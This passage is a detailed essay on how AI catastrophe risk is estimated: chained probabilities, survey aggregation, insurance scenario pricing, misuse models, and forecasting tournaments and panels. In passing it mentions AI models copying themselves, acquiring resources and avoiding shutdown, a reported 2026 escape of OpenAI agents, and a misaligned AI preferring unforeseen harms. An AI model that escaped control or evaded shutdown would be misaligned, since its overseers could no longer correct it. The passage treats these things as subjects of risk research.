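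Long chains have a related problem, sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six steps a probability of 80%, which makes the probability of the whole chain 26%. If someone then splits each step in two, the forecaster should give each half about 89% to keep the total the same. A forecaster who is reluctant to sound so sure and gives each half 80% again will get 7%. The estimate has fallen by almost three quarters only because the description became more detailed.

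The same reluctance can inflate the risk if the forecaster estimates the chance of safety instead. Suppose safety requires six things to go right, and the forecaster gives each of them 80%. The chance of safety is then 26%, and the risk is 74%. Eli Lifland, now one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, raised this kind of objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's framing might bias everyone who used it towards low estimates, because it focuses on how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than on how they might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

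Lifland compares his worry to one from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to describe the risk as many separate routes to disaster than as one chain. If several independent routes have probabilities r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 14%. Carlsmith's chain concerns AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so it leaves out deliberate misuse, for example by terrorists. But real routes are rarely independent. A single measure, such as a strict limit on the most capable systems, could block several at once. Listing many overlapping routes can also artificially raise the total, just as a long chain can artificially lower it.

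### Typical risk and average risk

Carlsmith gave one figure for each step. The health economist Alex Bates asked what happens if those figures are uncertain, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps. Each step has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and a forecaster thinks these equally likely and unrelated from one step to the next. There are eight equally likely combinations:

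| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Number of combinations | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as if the forecaster gave each step a probability of 0.5. But in half of the combinations the risk is below 1%. One low probability makes the whole product small, and a high probability at another step can't make up for it, because multiplying by a number below 1 never raises the product.

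Bates applied this reasoning to a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that someone builds human-level AI, they estimated the probability of each of six steps much like Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer for each step at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was at least 50%. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

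The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters use to combine several people's opinions. To calculate it exactly, a forecaster converts each probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and converts the result back to a probability. Bates's computer could not take the 5,000th root, so the 1.6% is an approximation. Very low values strongly influence this mean. In the three-step example it is 3.2%, while the ordinary mean is 12.5%. The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 products was 9.7%, about six times the 1.6%.

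For most decisions, the ordinary mean is the right one to use. Suppose the catastrophe in the three-step example would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 5 units would certainly prevent it. The expected loss without the precaution is 12.5 units, so the precaution is worth buying, even though in half of the cases it would cost more than the expected loss it prevents. Almost three quarters of the expected loss comes from the single worst combination, so a decision-maker who looked only at the typical case would ignore most of the risk.

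The spread does matter if people can find out which case they are in before they decide. With a perfect test, they would take the precaution only in the four combinations where the risk is above 5%. On average, they would spend 2.5 units on it and lose 0.35 units to catastrophes in the other four combinations, for a total of 2.85 instead of 5. This supports Bates's more practical conclusion that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the survey, self-described experts differed from the others mainly on whether misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. They gave that step a 76% probability, compared with 57% for all respondents.

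The result also depends heavily on treating the steps as unrelated. Suppose instead that all three steps in the example depend on one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to make AI safe, so that their probabilities are either all 0.9 or all 0.1, with equal chances. The risk is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the mean rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. There were signs of such a link in the survey, where people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. When Bates multiplied each person's own answers together instead of mixing answers from different people, the mean was about 17% rather than 9.7%.

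A deeper problem is that Bates used disagreement among 42 people to represent uncertainty about the world. If they all share a mistaken assumption, random mixing will not reveal it.

### Pricing imagined disasters

Some researchers have started to borrow methods from insurance, which already prices rare disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who uses only the historical record misses the last two groups. The paper proposes writing detailed scenarios to steadily move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and then having insurance underwriters put numbers on them.

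Their model is a standard one for insurers. Disasters of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate λ (lambda) per year, and each causes a loss with an average size ξ (xi). The expected loss per year is

λ × ξ

Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-assisted attack once in 200 years, with an average loss of $400 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an analyst who doesn't write scenarios has a 25% chance of thinking of this attack, their estimate will average $0.5 billion a year, which is $1.5 billion lower.

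The US government already does part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind, so an insurer could look up which of its customers had property in the affected area. But the insurers only had to estimate the size of the loss, which is easier than estimating how often such an event will happen. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both. Detail helps much less with frequency, because each added detail makes the exact scenario less likely, and the underwriters have to decide how wide a range of similar attacks it represents.

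In the proposal, one group writes the scenarios and a separate group estimates the numbers. This should provide some protection against frightening stories, since an underwriter with no stake in a story can give it a very low frequency. However, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process could wrongly lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology.

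Carpenter and colleagues also prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk, but the proof compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters', not with the true risk. If the attack in the example happens once in 20,000 years, the true expected loss is $20 million a year, and the analyst's $0.5 billion is much closer to that than the underwriters' $2 billion. They recognise that there is "no reality check" on imagined losses. They model the underwriters' mistakes about losses as random errors that average out to zero, but a mistake that all the underwriters shared would not average out.

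The assumption that disasters arrive independently is doubtful too. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and a failure of the power grid can spread to transport and finance. A misaligned AI system might prefer harms that people have not imagined, because people would be less prepared for them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems.

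### Inputs that remain guesses

The most detailed AI risk models so far deal with misuse, especially cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach that starts from historical data on attacks and then estimates how much AI adds to each part of the calculation. In simplified form,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage, the expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises each of these four inputs by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $203 million. But if each of the original inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the first figure could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $640 million. The models that Jackson and colleagues review represent this uncertainty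 by giving each input a range of values and repeating the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It identifies several inputs for which evidence is thin:

| Input | Available evidence | What modellers still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| How often people attempt an attack | Incident and threat reports, with many gaps | How many more would try if AI made it easier |
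| How much AI helps at each step | Benchmark scores and trials with novices | How test results translate into success against real targets |
| How the steps depend on one another | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| How defenders respond | Past attacks | How attack and defence will change as both sides adopt AI |
| The damage from an unprecedented event | Smaller events | Whether losses at a much larger scale follow the same pattern |

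Dependence between inputs is particularly hard to model. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Modelling these links requires still more numbers that nobody has measured.

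The historical baseline of attacks made without AI may also be getting harder to find. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. As more attackers use AI routinely, fewer attacks without it will be available for comparison, and researchers may have to run trials with recruited participants instead.

Modellers fill such gaps by asking experts, but few people know both a field such as biological weapons and how AI would change it. Some teams have used language models in place of experts. In some tests the models' estimates were close to people's, but that doesn't make them correct. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

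Models can also err by omitting scenarios. A model that covers only some of the ways to cause harm gives at best a lower limit on the total risk, so a low result is not evidence of safety. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has an established catalogue of attackers' methods. Loss of control has no such catalogue and no historical cases to build one from. The newer models are therefore least useful for the steps that matter most in Carlsmith's estimate.

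Researchers can't check these models against a record of catastrophes, as they can check a flood model against records of floods, but they can test parts of them. If a model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack, they can run a trial to check that. They can also vary each input to see which ones most affect the result, and concentrate on measuring those.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine risk estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they don't understand their systems well enough to prove what the systems will never do.

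The workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models built on different assumptions. Two models might estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks at $1 billion and $20 billion but still rank two safety measures in the same order by how much damage they would prevent. A government that had already decided to act could then choose between the measures without knowing which estimate was right, though it would need to know the total damage to decide how much to spend.

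## What panels of forecasters estimate and why they disagree

When researchers can only guess at the most important inputs from past cases and causal models, they can ask people for their judgement. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but a panel's answers show how much informed people agree, and a well-designed study can investigate why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, has run several such studies of AI risk since 2022.

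### The tournament of 2022

The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and about half were experts in fields related to threats to humanity. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and the institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations.

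Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
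| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of this gap. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world about as much. Under that assumption, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded and from 2% to 6% among the experts, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

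Some of the difference in estimates may have little to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Yet when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

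*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by the time it came.

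The experts who took part may also have been unusually worried about AI. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat AI as a major threat. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of people. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees made a personal guess that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this.

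### Rewards for predicting other people

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others most accurately got the highest scores.

To see why this might encourage accuracy, suppose ten people in separate rooms estimate the number of beans in a jar, and each earns more the closer they come to the median of the other nine. Anyone who expects the others to count carefully should do so too, because their answers are likely to converge only on the true number.

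If the jar has a label that reads "500", everyone can expect the others to write 500, so even someone who has counted 800 beans does best by writing 500. In AI forecasting, a well-known published estimate or the prevailing view in a forecaster's social circle can cause the same herding. Rewards for matching other people's answers should produce honest effort when people expect one another to look for the truth, have much the same evidence and have no easier way to settle on a number. These rewards penalise anyone who has noticed something the others have missed.

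Asking forecasters for both their own estimate and the median they expect from the group removes some of the pressure to conform. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects a median of 1% can report both. However, the reciprocal score then depends only on the predicted median, so thinking harder about the 10% doesn't improve the forecaster's score.

In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction by AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts. If people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the best-scoring fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting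 other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other's opinions.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time for each person. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy,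 which funded the study. Rosenberg and colleagues expected these "concerned" participants to put the risk above 10%.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, the two tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned outside experts on AI risk.

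The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction, as well as any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
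| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end of the study, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The researchers had chosen people for their opposing views, so the size of the gap is not evidence of opinion among experts in general. The study was useful for testing explanations of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four: the two sides had misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters wider than AI.

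Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. When each side listed the other's best arguments, the lists largely matched what the other side had written. For example, both knew that the sceptics considered it very hard to kill everyone, and that the concerned group saw aligning AI as a hard technical problem that nobody knew how to solve. Some participants still felt misunderstood by the other side, and people can summarise an argument without fully grasping it. But a lack of time or effort is no longer a convincing explanation for the disagreement.

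### How much a crux is worth

To test whether the sides disagreed about the near future, the participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. A good crux must be uncertain and have an answer that matters. Many dramatic events aren't uncertain enough, because a forecaster who considers them nearly impossible expects to learn little from seeing whether they happen.

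Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of a crux by how much the answer would improve a forecaster's logarithmic score, the penalty of −ln(p) for having given probability p to what happened. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at p expects a penalty of

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Suppose the forecaster gives the crux event a probability c, and would change the risk estimate to p₁ if the event happened and to p₀ if it didn't. Then

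value of the crux = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

If a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, a crux with a 50% chance of happening might move the estimate to 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The expected penalty is 0.500 now, and would be 0.611 at 30% and 0.325 at 10%. Those average 0.468, so learning how the crux turns out would reduce the expected penalty by 0.032. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.500, so the crux is worth only about 6.5% as much as certainty, even though it could halve the estimate.

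The example also follows a rule that limits every crux. The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present estimate, here 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. A sceptic who now puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that evidence from the next few years will raise that estimate to 1%, because a greater chance would already put the present estimate above 0.1%.

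### The crux that closes 5% of the gap

The question that would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because an evaluator would have to find that models have all three abilities.

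The pair with the median expected change for this question was a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| Evaluator finds the abilities by 2030? | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
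| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake saw a 15% chance of a "yes" and Yael a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined these into 22.2%, which makes the expected gap 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale they used for disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%. (They print the new gap as 21.48 points, apparently because they took 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, since both would become more worried but Yael much more so. The gap would narrow only if the answer were "no" and Yael became less worried. By Yael's probabilities, these two cases balance out and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from Blake assigning "no" a higher probability than Yael does. The crux is like a bet between them on what will happen by 2030, and settling it would leave most of their disagreement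 about the following seventy years unresolved.

Other questions would matter a great deal to only one group. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk if the event happens by 2030, compared with their starting estimates of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
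| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 28% | 1% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably saw such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, not as a reason to simply follow those people. But seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said that the answer would not affect their estimate. For pairs from opposite sides, the expected effect of that question was to widen the typical disagreement by about 10%.

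Participants could also agree that an event was important but disagree about how it would affect the risk. Ten of them thought that the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Such growth might show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people had learned to control it.

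Different expectations about the years to 2030 therefore explain little of the gap, at least when the cruxes are considered one at a time. Several surprises together might explain more of it, but the researchers did not ask about combinations. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method that could help with combinations, in which experts arrange informative questions about AI risk in a branching diagram. The estimates may also be fragile, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the cruxes. With eleven people in each group, many of the rankings could be due to chance.

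### Closer estimates over a thousand years

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of the fields that matter to the economy, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to master physical work and a "long tail" of remaining tasks, and thought people might decide against using it widely.

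The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up.)

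The longer horizon only partly explains why these estimates are closer. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, which included disasters that people could survive, it was less than five times the sceptics'. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio further, to 1.3.

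The two sides still disagree widely about the danger. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% among the more worried group and 1% among the sceptics, so they disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive. And if the sceptics are right about timing, people have centuries to prepare. Still, several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unworried, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

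The remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a few decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do dangerous things in the real world. They said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. As in the discussion of Carlsmith's report, laying out the steps needed for extinction pushes estimates down, and laying out the steps needed for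 survival pushes them up.

The concerned group may not prefer long arguments on every subject. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who expects no break can point to history. The researchers want to know whether the groups differ in this way in other debates too. If they do, more discussion of AI alone is unlikely to bring them together.

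### The expert panel of 2026

A larger panel gives a better picture of expert opinion than eleven people chosen for their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer regular surveys about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The estimates made without assumptions about AI progress appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

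| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts thought a catastrophe this century was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

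The 5% for 2100 is well below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for almost the same event, but the difference is not evidence that experts have become less worried. The 12% came from 30 people who had spent months on the subject, many of whom may have joined because they were already concerned. The panel is much larger, and the institute selected its members differently. The panel also answered five months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

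The table doesn't show how likely the panel considers rapid progress. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, the figures for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, and those for 2100 would imply 38%. But other scenarios are possible, and medians don't combine like this. A similar confusion arose over an earlier survey, in which the panel's figure for rapid progress was 23%. As a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out in 2025, this was a prediction of what share of panellists would later say that the scenario matched reality best, not the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected its wording.

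Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. Experts put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70%, and the public at 35%. Such an event is thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe, even measured by damage, so agreement about it is little evidence about the larger risk.

### Forecasts by AI models

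In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford describes. It asks four leading AI models for their forecasts and publishes the median. On 10 September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' figure for 2050 was three times the expert panel's, though the panel had answered three months earlier and the two questions were worded slightly differently. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

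AI models can answer hundreds of related questions, and answer them again whenever there is news, so AIRO is useful for tracking changes in forecasts. If the median doubled in a week, researchers could look for the cause immediately instead of waiting for the next survey. They can also use the models to test how a forecast depends on its assumptions. Each model predicted the highest score any AI would have on Epoch AI's capability index six months later. When the models assumed a score at the upper end of their predicted range, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

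The four models' forecasts are not independent, however, because two of the models come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic, and all of them learned from a large body of human writing that includes arguments and published estimates about AI risk. Their median may largely reflect what people have already written. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, but that is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2050 or 2100 will be. AIRO is also circular in the way Jackson and colleagues warn of, because the models are forecasting the behaviour of systems like themselves. A model that underestimated how dangerous such systems are would repeat the mistake in every forecast, so frequent updates would not correct it.

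### Warnings that change the outcome

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, and regulation looked more likely. If warnings from people like them helped bring this about, those warnings became less accurate as a result.

A *self-defeating* forecast prevents what it predicts, which makes it hard to tell apart from a false alarm. One sceptic mentioned the year-2000 computer bug as a prediction of doom that didn't come true. But programmers had spent years fixing the bug, so the lack of a disaster is poor evidence of what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warnings.

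A forecast that influences policy can be hard to get right, as well as hard to judge later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose strict controls, and they will impose controls only if forecasters put the risk at 5% or more. Publishing a forecast of 10% would lower the risk to 2%, while publishing 2% would leave it at 10%, so no published forecast would be right. An accurate forecast may be possible if governments respond more gradually. For example, if they removed one percentage point of risk for every point in the forecast, a forecast of 5% would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%.

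Conditional forecasts avoid this difficulty. A forecast of "10% without controls and 2% with them" stays true whatever governments do after reading it, and it shows them how much controls would reduce the risk. The panel's figures for slow and rapid progress are also conditional. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute used a similar approach in a workshop where experts and professional forecasters compared policies for reducing the risk from misaligned AI.

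When forecasters estimate the risk both with and without a policy, only one of the two estimates can be tested. If governments impose controls, nobody will find out whether the risk without them was 10%. Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about cause and effect. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who expects a *higher* risk if the US government regulates AI. The forecaster may think that regulation would help, but that the government would pass it only if AI had become alarming. A better way to estimate a law's effect would be to imagine a vote so close that chance decides it, and to compare the risk if the law passes with the risk if it fails.

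Forecasters find it particularly hard to predict how people would respond to a disaster. The concerned group considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI caused one event with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and then another at least ten times that size. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour, lower than the 25% they had started with. Individual answers after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%. Such disasters would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into controlling it. In 2026, the expert panel was still divided over whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

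## Whether short-term accuracy shows whom to trust

The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% can't both be good estimates of the risk by 2100. One way to judge between them before then is to see whose forecasts for the past few years came true, and to trust the same people about the rest of the century. Shortly before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because near-term events that stand in for distant ones are hard to find and feedback on accuracy comes slowly, though some of it has now arrived.

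### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The clearest error reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The main examples are scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

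| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models in general improved faster than expected, and this explains all four results. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the probabilities could be multiplied, so the experts would have given the whole set a chance of 1 in 500 and the superforecasters 1 in 32,000. That would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

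The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from a tendency to expect fast change in their own field. Both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

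Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2024 that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because earlier research had found domain experts less accurate. The results on these questions don't support that preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both groups did far better than educated members of the public, so the questions did measure some skill.

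Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. A formula that never predicts a disaster will score very well on such questions until a disaster happens, so its score is no reason to trust it about disasters.

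The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither consistently more worried nor consistently less worried than the rest. (Skill at predicting other participants' answers, by contrast, did go with lower estimates of AI risk.)

A weak link could still exist, because a correlation smaller than about 0.15 would be hard to tell from zero even if all 169 participants had answered every question. Luck on the 38 questions would also make any real link look weaker. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

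### Close for 2025, too slow for 2026

Two later reviews seem to disagree about how well people forecast AI. In one, Epoch AI scored forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter, made in a survey by AI Digest.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
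| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

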